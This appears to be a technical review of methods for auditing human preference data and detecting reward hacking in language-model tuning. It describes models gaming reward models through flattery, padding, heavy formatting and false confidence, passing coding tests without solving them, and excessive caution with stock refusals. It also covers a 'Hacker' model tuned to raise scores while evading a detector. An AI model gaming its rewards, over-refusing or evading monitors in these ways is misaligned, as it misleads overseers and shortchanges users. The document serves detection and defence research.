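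The regression predicted 71.3% of choices in held-out pairs, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data. No single feature moved the predicted win rate by more than about 6 points. Agreement with the user's beliefs and preferences was among the strongest features in every variant of the analysis, although an authoritative tone was stronger in some. Truthfulness also helped a response win. A reward model trained on these choices can therefore learn to reward both agreement and truth, which conflict whenever the user is wrong.

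Sharma and colleagues included a feature for being "concise and focused" but not a word count. Suppose that raters choose the longer response 60% of the time and don't care about agreement, but the agreeing response is usually longer. Without a word count, an audit could mistake their preference for length for a preference for agreement.

| | Pairs | Agreeing response chosen | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
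| Agreeing response is longer | 800 | 480 | 60% |
| Agreeing response is shorter | 200 | 80 | 40% |
| All pairs | 1,000 | 560 | 56% |

A regression on agreement alone gives agreement a weight of 0.24, as large as any effect in the hh-rlhf analysis. Adding a feature that records which response is longer gives length a weight of 0.41 and agreement a weight of zero. Adjusting for length can also mislead, because if raters value extra advice and no feature on the list records it, the regression will attribute its effect to length.

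### Letting the data supply the features

A fixed list of features misses any that aren't on it, both here and in controlled edits. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) instead derives the features from the responses in three steps.

1. An embedding model turns each response into a vector, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. The program subtracts one response's vector from the other's. A *sparse autoencoder*, a network that re-expresses vectors as a few active features, then learns to rebuild these differences from 32 features, of which about four are active for any one pair.
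2. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strongly active and describes what separates the responses, for example "uses emojis". To test the description's fidelity, a second model uses it to label 300 other pairs, marking which response fits it better. The program keeps the description only if these marks correlate significantly with the feature's actual values.
3. A logistic regression estimates how the feature affects raters' choices, with the difference in word count as a control.

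The fidelity test removes descriptions that are plainly wrong but lets imprecise ones through. With 300 pairs and a correction for 32 tests, a description can pass with a correlation of about 0.18, which explains only about 3% of the variation in the feature. Movva and colleagues treat the descriptions as a starting point and advise developers to read examples before acting on a description.

The researchers applied the method to seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. The features predicted raters' choices with an average AUROC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model fine-tuned on the same data. The features therefore capture about two-thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing. In one dataset, some raters explained their choices in writing, and these explanations matched at least one of the pair's active features 60% of the time, compared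 with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features.

The table lists some of the effects. LMArena is the later name of Chatbot Arena. PRISM and Community Alignment are datasets built to capture how people's values differ. The Reddit data use votes on replies.

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses Markdown headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
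| hh-rlhf | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| Reddit | Gives a definite, unqualified answer | +8 |
| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions instead of staying neutral | −8 |
| Community Alignment | Is optimistic and omits criticism | +12 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |

These figures are on a different scale from Sharma's. Movva and colleagues define the change as the difference in response A's win rate between pairs where A has the feature and pairs where B has it. If two responses are otherwise equal, −31 points means that the refusal wins about 35% of the time, not 19%. Sharma's largest effect would be about 12 points on this scale. The regression also takes one feature at a time, so it can attribute the same choices to two overlapping features. On LMArena, avoiding sexual content overlaps with refusing, and it took a separate check to show that voters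 disliked each independently.

Some features have opposite effects in different datasets. For example, flippant jokes raise the predicted win rate on Reddit and LMArena but lower it on hh-rlhf. Developers often mix several datasets, and in an audit of the mixture, large opposite effects could average out to a small one. Auditing each source separately avoids this.

#### Acting on the findings

The strongest effect on LMArena came largely from pairs in which one response correctly refused a harmful request and the other complied. Voters overwhelmingly chose the response that complied. Movva and colleagues reversed the label on the 1,000 pairs where this feature was strongest and retrained the reward model. Its accuracy on the safety section of RewardBench 2 rose 37 percentage points, from 8.9% to 46.2% (reported as "+37%" in the paper's abstract). Guessing would score 25%. Accuracy on the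 other sections didn't change significantly.

The experiment shows that an audit can trace a fault to particular pairs and that correcting those pairs changes the reward model. It didn't include tuning a language model against that reward model, so it doesn't show how one would behave. The original labels recorded the voters' real preference, so reversing them meant deciding that this preference should not count. The developer has to make that decision because it can't be derived from the regression.

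The first two steps of the method need no ratings, so a developer can run them before paying any raters, to check what a scorer could learn from the ratings. PRISM samples its responses from 21 models, and the responses differ mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer. Community Alignment asks one model for four responses with diverse values, and these differ more in content. If no pair in a dataset has one hedged response and one unhedged response, a scorer can't learn from the ratings how much raters value hedging. Its scores for hedged answers will instead come from its earlier training or from features that resemble hedging.

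### Turning ratings into written principles

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) uses a short list of rules, instead of numerical features, to describe a preference dataset. In constitutional AI, a language model follows written principles to decide which responses are better. The inverse method infers the principles from the decisions.

A language model sees a pair of responses and the rater's choice, then proposes rules that would explain that choice, such as "select the more polite output". The program groups similar rules and keeps one from each group. A language model applies each remaining rule to the pairs, voting for one response or declaring the rule irrelevant. The program discards rules that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs or that don't help to recover the raters' choices. It ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect ones, and the top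 few become the *constitution*. To test the constitution, a language model uses it to predict raters' choices in new pairs.

The clearest evidence that the rules carry information about the data comes from reversed labels. Findeis and colleagues swapped the winner and loser in every pair of AlpacaEval, a set of 648 pairs with human ratings. GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed choices without a constitution, and with 66% when given one drawn from only 65 pairs. On the original labels the constitution made little difference, because GPT-4o already shared most of the raters' preferences. This is a problem for auditing because a developer's data will usually look more like the original labels, and a language model may then predict the choices well from its own preferences even if the rules are wrong.

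Findeis and colleagues also used the method to look for biases. They generated 400 rules from 1,000 pairs, picked out suspicious ones by hand and tested them on about 13,000 pairs. The rule to select the response that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" matched 57.1% of the relevant choices on Chatbot Arena and 57.7% on PRISM. A rule favouring numbered lists matched 73% on AlpacaEval and 72% on PRISM, though it applied to far fewer pairs.

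Such rules need careful wording. The model marked the length rule as relevant to about 97% of pairs on Chatbot Arena and PRISM, but it is unlikely that nearly every pair contained an overlong response. The model probably treated "overly lengthy" as "longer". If so, the figures show that raters tend to prefer longer responses, although the rule's wording suggests that they like padding.

Movva and colleagues report that their own method finds more than 1.5 times as many significant preferences as Inverse Constitutional AI, and that it finds unsafe preferences in LMArena that Inverse Constitutional AI misses. Inverse Constitutional AI's written rules still have an advantage when a developer has only a few dozen preference pairs, which are too few to train an autoencoder.

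### What a reward model takes from the data

A bias in the ratings may be weaker in the reward model, and the reward model may have biases that the ratings can't explain. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) compares the ratings with the reward model. The method needs a trained reward model, so it takes more resources than an audit of the data alone, but a developer can still use it before tuning the language model.

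They had GPT-4 Turbo label the responses in hh-rlhf for 19 features. Two were targets, helpfulness and harmlessness, which the data should teach. The other 17, such as eloquence and positive sentiment, were "spoilers" that a reward model might learn by accident. A regression then estimates each feature's *imprint*, the number of points that it adds to the score when the prompt and the other features stay the same:

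reward = baseline for the prompt + β₁ × feature₁ + β₂ × feature₂ + …

Revel and colleagues measured feature imprints in an open reward model before and after training on hh-rlhf. The imprint of harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09, while that of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. The model already favoured eloquence before this training, which weakened the preference but did not remove it. A developer who audited only hh-rlhf would therefore have missed the source of the preference for eloquence, which is a reason to audit every dataset used to train the reward model.

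The other measure, *alignment resistance*, is the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the rejected response at least as high as the chosen one. It fell from 43% before training to 26% after, though the reward model ranked 8% of all pairs correctly before training and incorrectly after. GPT-4 Turbo rated the two responses equally helpful and harmless in 73% of pairs. In the remaining pairs, its choice matched the rater's in 86% of those that the reward model ranked correctly both before and after training, but in only 34% of those that the reward model got wrong both times.

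When two separately trained models both disagree with a label, the label may be wrong, or the models may share a bias. Some disagreement with the labels is unavoidable, because raters disagree with one another and no model can match them all. Developers should therefore have people review these pairs rather than count them all as labeling errors.

#### Memorising how the dataset was made

A reward model can also predict choices from accidents of how the data came together. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, measured this with *counterfactual memorisation*:

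memorisation = P(correct | pair in the training data) − P(correct | pair held out)

Verhoeven and colleagues trained 25 reward models on different subsets of the same dataset, so that 20 models trained on each pair and five did not. A pair's memorisation score is the difference between the two groups' average probability of ranking it correctly. If the average is 0.95 for models that trained on the pair and 0.40 for the others, the score is 0.55, and the models that rank it correctly do so mainly because they have seen the answer. The researchers then looked for features that predict which pairs have high scores.

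In PRISM, one of the strongest predictors was which of the 21 language models had written the responses. The reward models favoured the style of some models and memorised the pairs in which a favoured model lost. This may be one source of the preference for particular models' styles that Fein and colleagues found in finished reward models.

In Community Alignment, all the responses to a prompt come from a single model, so the reward models couldn't use that shortcut, but memorisation was high for raters with at most a secondary education. These raters didn't differ from the others in their English or in the topics they discussed, but nearly all of them had joined in a second wave of recruitment. A report that reward models memorise "user sampling" refers to how the researchers recruited the raters, not to how people use a chatbot.

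In both datasets, the reward models ranked new pairs well when raters had chosen the longer or more complex response, but had to memorise pairs where they had not. In PRISM, these included pairs where the chosen response was a single word. A reward model can therefore rank short answers correctly in its training data and still favour longer responses in new pairs.

These results are associations, and each held-out estimate rests on only five small reward models, although a reduced version with a larger model led to the same conclusions. They are still a good reason to distrust accuracy on a random sample of held-out pairs, which come from the same language models and groups of raters as the training data. Holding out all the responses from one language model, or all the choices from one group of raters, is a harder test. A developer can also try to predict the choices from the metadata alone.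 If the names of the two language models predict 65% of choices, a scorer could reach 65% accuracy by recognising their styles alone. Some models do write better answers, so the developer should also check how well the scorer ranks two responses from the same model.

### Checking the raters

The same average over all raters can have very different causes. If the agreeing response wins 56% of the time, every rater may lean slightly towards agreement, or 12% of raters may always choose it while the rest are indifferent (0.12 + 0.88 × 0.5 = 0.56). A developer could fix the second problem by removing or retraining those raters, but would need to know which rater made each choice.

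Movva and colleagues give each rater in Community Alignment a separate coefficient. Raters varied most in their preference for paragraphs over bulleted lists. Raters overall preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. Unusual raters aren't necessarily careless, so those flagged by simple checks should get a closer look before anyone discards their work. The warning signs below are invented.

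| Check | Warning sign | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the longer response | 45 of 50 pairs, when raters overall do so 60% of the time | The rater values detail |
| Choosing the first response | 65 of 100 pairs, with the order shuffled | Chance |
| Speed | 10 seconds for a prompt and two responses totalling 550 words | One response was obviously broken |
| Repeated pairs | The same choice on 11 of 20 | The pairs were close |

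If a rater has the usual 60% tendency to choose the longer response, the probability of choosing it at least 45 times out of 50 is about three in a million. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for such a result, though the rater's taste could easily explain it. The check for choosing the first response is easier to interpret, because nobody has a good reason to prefer a position when the order is random. Chance matters more in this check, since about one honest rater in 570 would pick the first response at least 65 times out of 100, and the developer should expect one or two false alarms among 1,000 raters. A rater who reads 550 words in ten seconds is reading 3,300 words a minute, more than ten times the normal speed.

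Repeated pairs work best with the order reversed the second time. A rater who clicks at random will make the same choice about half the time, and one who always clicks the first response never will. A rater who always picks the longer response will be perfectly consistent, so this check can't replace the one for length. Even a careful rater who picks their real favourite 90% of the time will repeat their choice on only 82% of pairs (0.9² + 0.1²). With 20 repeated pairs, the margin of error is about 17 percentage points, so the check can find the worst raters but can't rank the others.

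The developer can then run the feature regression with and without the flagged raters. If the effect of length nearly disappears without them, a few people were producing it. If it barely changes, raters in general share the preference, and removing individuals won't help.

### Shortcut or real taste

None of these methods can show from the ratings alone whether a preference is a shortcut. Movva and colleagues stress that their features correlate with raters' choices but may not cause them, and that a model can learn a feature in either case. A developer can therefore use the correlation to identify what a scorer may reward, but not to determine whether the reward is deserved.

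The largest effect in the table comes from Community Alignment, where raters strongly disfavoured responses that emphasised sustainability, although 75% of them described their politics as centre or left. The examples suggest that sustainability had little to do with what the users had asked, so the raters were probably rejecting irrelevant material, which is a sound judgement. A reward model could still learn to mark down any mention of sustainability, including in answers to people who had asked about it.

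The evidence on agreement with users is also mixed. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade how much each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement, then compared the chosen and rejected responses in three datasets.

| Dataset | Chosen response agrees more | Equal | Chosen response agrees less | More agreeable response wins, leaving out ties |
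|---|---|---|---|---|
| hh-rlhf | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

The 59% for hh-rlhf is close to the 56% maximum for any one feature in Sharma's regression, even though the 59% isn't adjusted for length or anything else. The two studies differ mainly in how they interpret such an effect. Sharma's team took it as a sign that the data reward sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that agreeing with someone who is right is not sycophantic, and that the effect was often largest when the user was right. On hh-rlhf, chosen responses were more agreeable than rejected ones by 14.5 points when the user had made a valid factual claim, but by only 3.4 points when the user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal one. The margin for invalid moral or interpersonal claims was 23.4 points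 on Chatbot Arena, which looks much more like a shortcut, and −2.3 points on Community Alignment.

A preference for the same feature can thus be mostly deserved in one dataset and mostly undeserved in another. Bhattacharjee and colleagues could separate the cases only by adding information about whether the user was right, which the ratings lack. They got this from a grader, whose judgments of whether agreement was inappropriate matched the human majority on about 92% of a test set.

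An audit of formatting preferences needs a different kind of outside evidence. LMArena's 19-point preference for Markdown could come from voters who find lists easier to use or from voters who only glance at the layout before choosing. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that people preferred the structured response in controlled pairs about as often as reward models did, which suggests that much of this preference is real taste, at least for questions like the ones they tested.

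False confidence is the hardest of the common forms to judge this way. Movva and colleagues left out questions with correct answers partly because text embeddings are unlikely to record whether an answer is true. Their method can show that Reddit users favour definite answers by 8 points, but not how many of those answers were wrong, and the ratings won't show this either if the voters didn't check.

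## Reading warning signs from training runs and model internals

A developer who orders 1,560 human comparisons for a checkpoint may still be waiting for them when the tuning run ends. Human readers can also miss errors, such as a wrong date stated confidently. But the tuning program records the score and the KL distance as it runs, and the reward model and the tuned model each compute thousands of internal numbers for every answer. If gaming leaves a trace in these numbers, a developer can find it within minutes and stop the run.

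There is good reason to expect such a trace. A reward model reduces a long internal vector to a single score, so two answers can both score 2.0 for quite different reasons, and the vector may preserve that difference.

### Signs that need no access to internals

The easiest sign to check is a score that rises unusually fast relative to the model's KL distance from its starting point. If the score has been rising by about 0.2 per unit of KL distance and then rises by 1.0 over the next unit, the model may have found a feature that raises the score a lot with only a small change in its answers. The developer should read some of those answers before continuing.

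Some kinds of gaming don't produce a sudden rise in the score, so a rule that flags jumps won't suit them. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) plots the score and true performance of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model during three tuning runs. In the run where the model learned to pass coding tests without solving the problems, the score accelerated sharply as performance collapsed. In the sycophancy run, the two rose together for a long time and then gradually diverged. In the length run, performance peaked early and fell while the score kept climbing, much as in Gao's experiments.

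Another sign is disagreement among reward models. A developer trains several on the same comparisons, varying the random starting weights, and scores each answer with all of them. The models should agree where the training data determine the score well, but their scores spread out on unfamiliar kinds of answers, where each model has to extrapolate. Because a single score has no absolute meaning, the developer should subtract each reward model's score for the starting model's answer to the same prompt before comparing scores. Suppose that, after this subtraction, five reward models give one of the tuned model's answers 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1, and another 0.4, 1.2, 1.7, 3.1 and 3.6. Both average 2.0, but the standard deviation is 0.07 for the first answer and 1.33 for the second.

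Coste and colleagues (2023) used such ensembles to make tuning safer. Miao and colleagues compare their method with three of Coste's variants, which tune on the average score, on the lowest score, or on the average with a penalty for disagreement. In the example, tuning on the lowest score would give the two answers scores of 1.9 and 0.4.

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it, because the members can share the same error. If five reward models each add half a point for headings, they agree on that bonus, and averaging their scores leaves it in place. If each model also has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.2, averaging reduces that standard deviation to 0.09. Disagreement therefore reveals only the errors that the members don't share. A shortcut that comes from the raters' choices is likely to be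 shared, since every member trained on those choices.

The results from Beigi and colleagues fit this account. Ordinary tuning raised the Llama model's sycophancy rate from 34.1% to 67.6%. Tuning on an ensemble's average score raised it to 49.8%, avoiding about half the increase. For gaming of coding tests, the ensemble avoided less than a third of the increase. A baseline that retrains the reward model on answers where an ensemble disagrees did slightly better on both problems. Beigi and colleagues attribute its remaining failures to biases in the shared training data, but they did not test this explanation separately.

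### Measuring distance from the starting model's answers

Miao and colleagues look for tuned answers that differ from anything the starting model would write, but they measure the difference inside a specially trained reward model, InfoRM. An ordinary reward model can carry any feature of the text through to its last layer. InfoRM has to pass each answer through a narrow random vector first, and its training limits how much that vector can record:

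maximise log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) − β · KL(vector's distribution ‖ standard normal)

The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry objective. The second, summed over both answers, penalises information about the answer in the vector, so training should keep only information that helps to predict the raters' choices. Shortcuts can remain, because if raters favour long answers, length helps to predict their choices and InfoRM may still keep it. In practice, models tuned against InfoRM wrote considerably shorter answers than models tuned against a standard reward model.

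The detector has four steps.

1. Run the starting model's answers through InfoRM and collect their vectors.
2. Compute the mean μ of these vectors and their covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each coordinate varies and which coordinates vary together.
3. For each tuned answer, with vector s, compute the squared *Mahalanobis distance*: D² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ).
4. Convert D² to a p-value with the chi-squared distribution, and flag the answer if the p-value is below 0.01.

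The share of tuned answers that the test flags is the *Mahalanobis Outlier Probability*, or MOP.

A two-dimensional example shows the matrix's effect. Suppose one coordinate, x, tracks how much detail an answer contains and the other, y, tracks its length, although real coordinates have no such labels. Both are measured in standard deviations from the starting model's average. The starting model's longer answers usually contain more detail, with a correlation of 0.8, so the formula becomes D² = (x² − 1.6xy + y²) / 0.36. In two dimensions, the p-value is e^(−D²/2).

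| Tuned answer | Detail (x) | Length (y) | Straight-line distance | D² | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and detailed | 2 | 2 | 2.8 | 4.4 | 0.11 |
| Long with little detail | −2 | 2 | 2.8 | 40 | 0.000000002 |
| Short with a lot of detail | 2 | −2 | 2.8 | 40 | 0.000000002 |

All three answers are the same straight-line distance from the average. The Mahalanobis distance flags the padded answer but not the long, detailed one, because the starting model often writes answers like the detailed one. Miao and colleagues also found in practice that the Mahalanobis distance separated gaming from normal answers, while the straight-line distances for the two groups overlapped heavily.

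The last row shows the main weakness. The distance measures how unusual an answer is for the starting model, not how bad it is. A short answer packed with detail is what a developer hopes tuning will produce, but it is as much of an outlier as the padded one.

#### What the outlier share has shown

Miao and colleagues tested the measure on fifteen datasets and four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. GPT-4 labelled the tuned models' answers as gaming or normal, following guidelines that list excessive caution, off-target replies and verbose or repetitive text. Answers labelled as gaming lay far from the starting distribution, while normal tuned answers stayed close to it. During tuning against a standard reward model, the MOP was low at first and then rose sharply. This tuning also lowered the models' win rates, as judged by GPT-4.

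These results come from ordinary tuning runs, which makes them more relevant than results from models trained to misbehave. But the main evidence is plots that show the groups separating, without a precision, recall or AUROC that a developer could compare with other detectors. The guidelines also emphasise faults visible in the text. Miao and colleagues do not name flattery or false confidence among their examples, so it is unclear whether an answer that states a wrong date in an ordinary style would be an outlier.

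The method needs InfoRM, because outliers in a standard reward model's vectors did not reliably correspond to gaming. But a developer can monitor a model with InfoRM without tuning against it, as Miao and colleagues did with models they had tuned against a standard reward model.

The 1% threshold also needs checking, because the chi-squared test assumes that the starting model's vectors follow a normal distribution. Miao and colleagues enforce this approximately by keeping only samples inside a high-probability region, but discarding the outer samples lowers the measured variance. In the two-dimensional example, keeping the inner 90% would shrink the variances by about a quarter, and the test would then flag about 3% of the starting model's own answers instead of 1%. A developer should therefore measure the MOP on fresh answers from the starting model and use that as the baseline.

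Miao and colleagues also penalise the Mahalanobis distance during tuning, and the resulting models have a low MOP. Penalising the distance is expected to lower the MOP, so a low value can't confirm that the gaming has gone. GPT-4's preference for these models' answers is better evidence. A developer who adds a detector to the training objective needs a different one to check the result.

### Training a classifier on the reward model's vectors

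The reward model's vectors might contain information about quality that distance from the starting model doesn't capture. Beigi and colleagues train a classifier, the Auditor, to use that information. It reads the vector just before the reward model's final score and estimates the probability that a high-scoring answer is good rather than exploitative. The Auditor is a small network of 25 to 50 million parameters, and the reward model stays fixed throughout.

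The classifier, called the Auditor, needs examples of both good and exploitative answers. For the good ones, Beigi and colleagues use answers that people chose in the preference data and check them against task-specific measures. The exploitative ones come from a second language model, the Hacker, which they tune to raise the score while avoiding detection. They alternate between training the Auditor and the Hacker, so the Auditor keeps training on answers that its earlier version missed.

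Some of the Hacker's high-scoring answers may be good, and labelling them all as exploits would teach the Auditor the wrong lesson. Beigi and colleagues therefore rank them by a measure of suspicion:

suspicion = (1 − C) × G

G is how much the Hacker's answer outscores the answer that people preferred, divided by the gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers. G is zero if the Hacker's answer scores no higher than the preferred one. C is the cosine of the angle between two directions in the reward model's internal space, one from the rejected answer to the preferred answer and the other from the rejected answer to the Hacker's. A C near 1 means the Hacker's answer differs from the rejected one in much the same way as the preferred answer does.

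If the rejected answer scores 0.5, the preferred answer 1.5 and the Hacker's answer 3.0, G is 1.5. With C at 0.9, the suspicion is only 0.15, and the Hacker may simply have written a better answer. With C at 0.2, the suspicion is 1.2, because the answer gained its extra score by moving in a direction that the human choice doesn't support.

Beigi and colleagues tested how well Auditors detect sycophancy, length bias and gaming of coding tests in two Llama models and one Qwen model, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For one comparison, they collected 500 good and 500 exploitative answers, all with high reward-model scores.

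| Method | Average for good answers | Average for exploitative answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model's score | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.02 |
| GPT-4, reading the text | 0.78 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| Auditor | 0.89 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The reward model's near tie results from how the researchers selected the answers. The comparison with GPT-4 is more informative and supports the claim that the internal vectors contain evidence that is hard to get from the text. The Auditors' AUROCs were 0.82 for sycophancy, 0.79 for length and 0.84 for coding tests. Training on all the Hacker's answers, without the suspicion filter, lowered the average AUROC from 0.82 to 0.74. Auditors trained on one kind of gaming varied in how well they detected other kinds.

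The reported error rates don't agree with these AUROCs. For sycophancy, Beigi and colleagues report that the Auditor wrongly classifies 6.8% of one group and 8.6% of the other. If it gets 93.2% of good answers and 91.4% of exploits right, it must rank the exploit as more suspicious in at least 0.932 × 0.914, or 85%, of pairs, so the AUROC can't be below 0.85. The reported figure is 0.82. The discrepancy is larger for length, where the error rates imply an AUROC of at least 0.89 but the reported one is 0.79. The two sets of figures must come from different data, and the AUROCs are safer to rely on.

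The 500 good answers come from the preference data, while the exploits come from the Hacker, so an Auditor could separate the two groups partly by recognising the Hacker's style. Comparing good and exploitative answers from the same model would remove this possibility.

Using the Auditor during tuning gives better evidence that it detects something real. Beigi and colleagues reduced the reward for answers that the Auditor rated as suspicious, then separately tested whether the tuned Llama model kept to correct answers when users disagreed. Its sycophancy rate was 36.4% instead of 67.6%, and its helpfulness score barely changed. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that the method can still miss failures that come from the preference data itself. If raters preferred flattering answers, those answers will tend to get low suspicion scores because they match the data.

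### Reconstructing what the tuning rewarded

The Auditor needs the reward model's internal vectors, which a developer using DPO or a commercial LLM judge doesn't have. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026), from largely the same team, needs only answers from the model before and after tuning. It infers a reward that would explain the change, then looks for the parts of that reward that correspond to gaming.

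To infer the reward, Beigi and colleagues mix one tuned answer with four from the starting model, all to the same prompt, and train a network to pick out the tuned one:

P(answer i is the tuned one) = e^R(i) / (sum of e^R over all five answers)

If the network gives the tuned answer a reward of 2 and each of the four others 0, it assigns the tuned answer a probability of 7.39 / 11.39, or 65%, compared with 20% for guessing. With enough data and a flexible enough network, R approaches the log ratio behind DPO's implicit score, up to a constant for each prompt. But a separate network computes R from the text, and a developer can examine that network's parts.

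The reconstructed reward reflects everything that tuning changed, including genuine improvements. To separate them, Beigi and colleagues train a sparse autoencoder on the network's last internal vector. The final layer is linear, so the reward becomes a sum of contributions from individual features. They then compare each feature's average contribution on known examples of gaming with its usual contribution:

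H = (average on gaming examples − usual average) / usual standard deviation

Suppose a feature for restating the question usually adds 0.1 to the reward, with a standard deviation of 0.2, but adds 0.6 on the gaming examples. Its H is 2.5, above the threshold of 2, so the method marks it as a gaming feature. A feature for relevant advice might add 0.9 on the same examples but usually add 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.3. Its H would be 0.33, so the method would not mark it. An answer's gaming score is the total contribution of the marked features.

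Beigi and colleagues checked the reconstruction against five known reward models, mainly with Llama-2-7B. The rank correlation between the reconstructed and true rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89. They then tested detection on three kinds of gaming, using AUROC to compare their method with the original reward model's score and a simple rule for each kind.

| Kind of gaming | Reward model's score | Simple rule | IR³ |
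|---|---|---|---|
| Overoptimisation against a gold reward model | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Length | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Excessive caution | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

These AUROCs are the highest of any detector in this group, although the datasets differ. For length, the simple rule alone achieves about three-quarters of the detector's improvement over guessing. The detector's advantage is much clearer for excessive caution, where the marked features include stock refusals, hedges and appeals to safety.

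According to the paper's abstract, the method identifies gaming features with more than 90% precision, and the introduction gives the same figure for gaming answers, but no table reports precision. The nearest figure is the area under the precision–recall curve, which is roughly the average precision across all levels of recall and was 0.78 to 0.84. Precision could exceed 90% at a strict threshold, but a developer would need to know how many real cases that threshold misses. The headline correlation of 0.89 is also the best of the five rather than a typical result.

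The method also needs roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples of the kind of gaming it is meant to find. These examples guide its search, although Beigi and colleagues write that it discovers the features of each kind without being told what to look for. It is best suited to a developer who has already found some gaming another way and wants to know which features of the answers earned the reward and how widely they occur.

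### Reading the tuned model as it writes

A detector can also read the tuned model's internal vectors, which might reveal gaming before the answer is complete. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao tested this in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026), using Falcon3-7B, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on ordinary instructions and another on School of Reward Hacks, a dataset of answers that exploit how a task is graded.

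At every token, their monitor records the vectors in several layers. A sparse autoencoder for each layer turns them into features, and a linear classifier estimates the probability that they came from the copy trained on gaming. The monitor averages these probabilities over the tokens and layers, then flags the answer if the average is at least 0.5. To test the monitor on models it had not seen, Wilhelm and colleagues fine-tuned further copies on mixtures of the two datasets. They used GPT-4o's judgement of the finished answers as the ground truth. The table gives F1 scores.

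| Share of gaming examples in fine-tuning | Falcon | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 5% | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.897 |
| 10% | 0.868 | 0.837 | 0.862 |
| 50% | 0.903 | 0.946 | 0.868 |
| 90% | 0.868 | 0.941 | 0.862 |
| 100% | 0.903 | 0.961 | 0.784 |

F1 depends on how common gaming is, so these high scores may overstate how well the monitor detects it. If GPT-4o judged 80% of a model's answers to be gaming, a monitor that flagged every answer would have a precision of 80%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 0.89. If the ordinary copies never gamed, recall is undefined because there were no real cases to find, so the perfect scores in the top row must use some other convention, such as counting correctly passed answers. AUROCs for each mixed model would be easier to interpret.

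A more basic problem is that the training labels are based on which copy of the model produced the text, not on whether a particular answer games its grader. The classifier could partly be detecting the style or subject matter of the School of Reward Hacks data. The mixed models provide a partial check because GPT-4o judged their answers one at a time, but those models were trained on the same data.

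When the models reasoned step by step before answering, the signal in Llama was strongest near the start and then faded, while in Qwen it grew towards the end. Falcon's pattern depended on the mixture. A monitor that read only the first 64 tokens to stop a bad answer early would therefore work much better for Llama than for Qwen. Developers testing a model before release can wait for the whole answer, so they can avoid this problem by averaging over all the tokens.

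### Predicting gaming before it appears

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, has tried to detect gaming while it is still too rare to observe. Its experiments concern coding problems with flawed automatic checks, not preference signals, but the statistical method could apply to either. If a model games one answer in 50,000, a developer would have to sample about 50,000 answers to expect a single case. *Importance sampling* reduces that number by starting the model off with reasoning that makes gaming likely, then correcting for how unlikely the model was to begin that way:

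estimate = average of [1 if the answer games, otherwise 0] × p / q

Here p is the probability that the model being tested would write that opening, and q is the probability that the source of the openings would write it. Suppose p is one in ten million, q is one in a thousand, and 20% of the answers that follow are gaming. The estimated rate is 0.2 × 0.0001, or one in 50,000. EleutherAI took its openings from a copy of the same model fine-tuned on exploitative solutions, because a related model writes openings that the tested model is more likely to produce.

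The estimated rates were inaccurate early in training, when they would be most useful. At the first checkpoint of a 20-billion-parameter model, the estimate was 3 in a billion, while direct sampling gave about 3 in 10,000. Across the early checkpoints, the estimates were between two and five orders of magnitude too low. Some later estimates exceeded 1, which is impossible for a probability.

EleutherAI found that the early errors likely occurred because most early cases involved no reasoning about exploiting the check. The model followed an ordinary line of thought and happened to produce code that exploited the check, so openings that contained deliberate reasoning did not reflect how most early exploits arose. The same difficulty could be worse for preference signals, since a model can pad or flatter without reasoning about its score.

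The trend in the estimates was more useful than their level. EleutherAI used the slope over the earliest checkpoints to predict which kinds of gaming would later exceed a rate of 10%. The AUROC was 0.90, rising to 1.00 with slightly later checkpoints. With openings from an unrelated model, the AUROCs were 0.63 and 0.82. There were only 16 cases, six of which exceeded 10%. An AUROC of 0.90 therefore means the slopes correctly ranked 54 of the 60 possible pairs of a case that exceeded 10% and one that did not.

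EleutherAI calls the results promising but inconclusive, because the task was too easy. Eight of the ten negative cases came from models that had never trained on exploits, so the method mostly had to tell those models apart from one that had. Predicting whether a single ordinary tuning run will lead to gaming is much harder, and a real model may find a kind of gaming that nobody is monitoring.

### What the flags mean in an ordinary tuning run

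Researchers trained most of these detectors on gaming they had deliberately produced. The Auditor's exploits come from a model tuned to find them, and both Wilhelm's team and EleutherAI fine-tuned models on examples of gaming. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that reinforcement learning produced gaming in Qwen models only very slowly unless researchers prompted the models to look for it. The group switched to fine-tuning to get enough cases to study.

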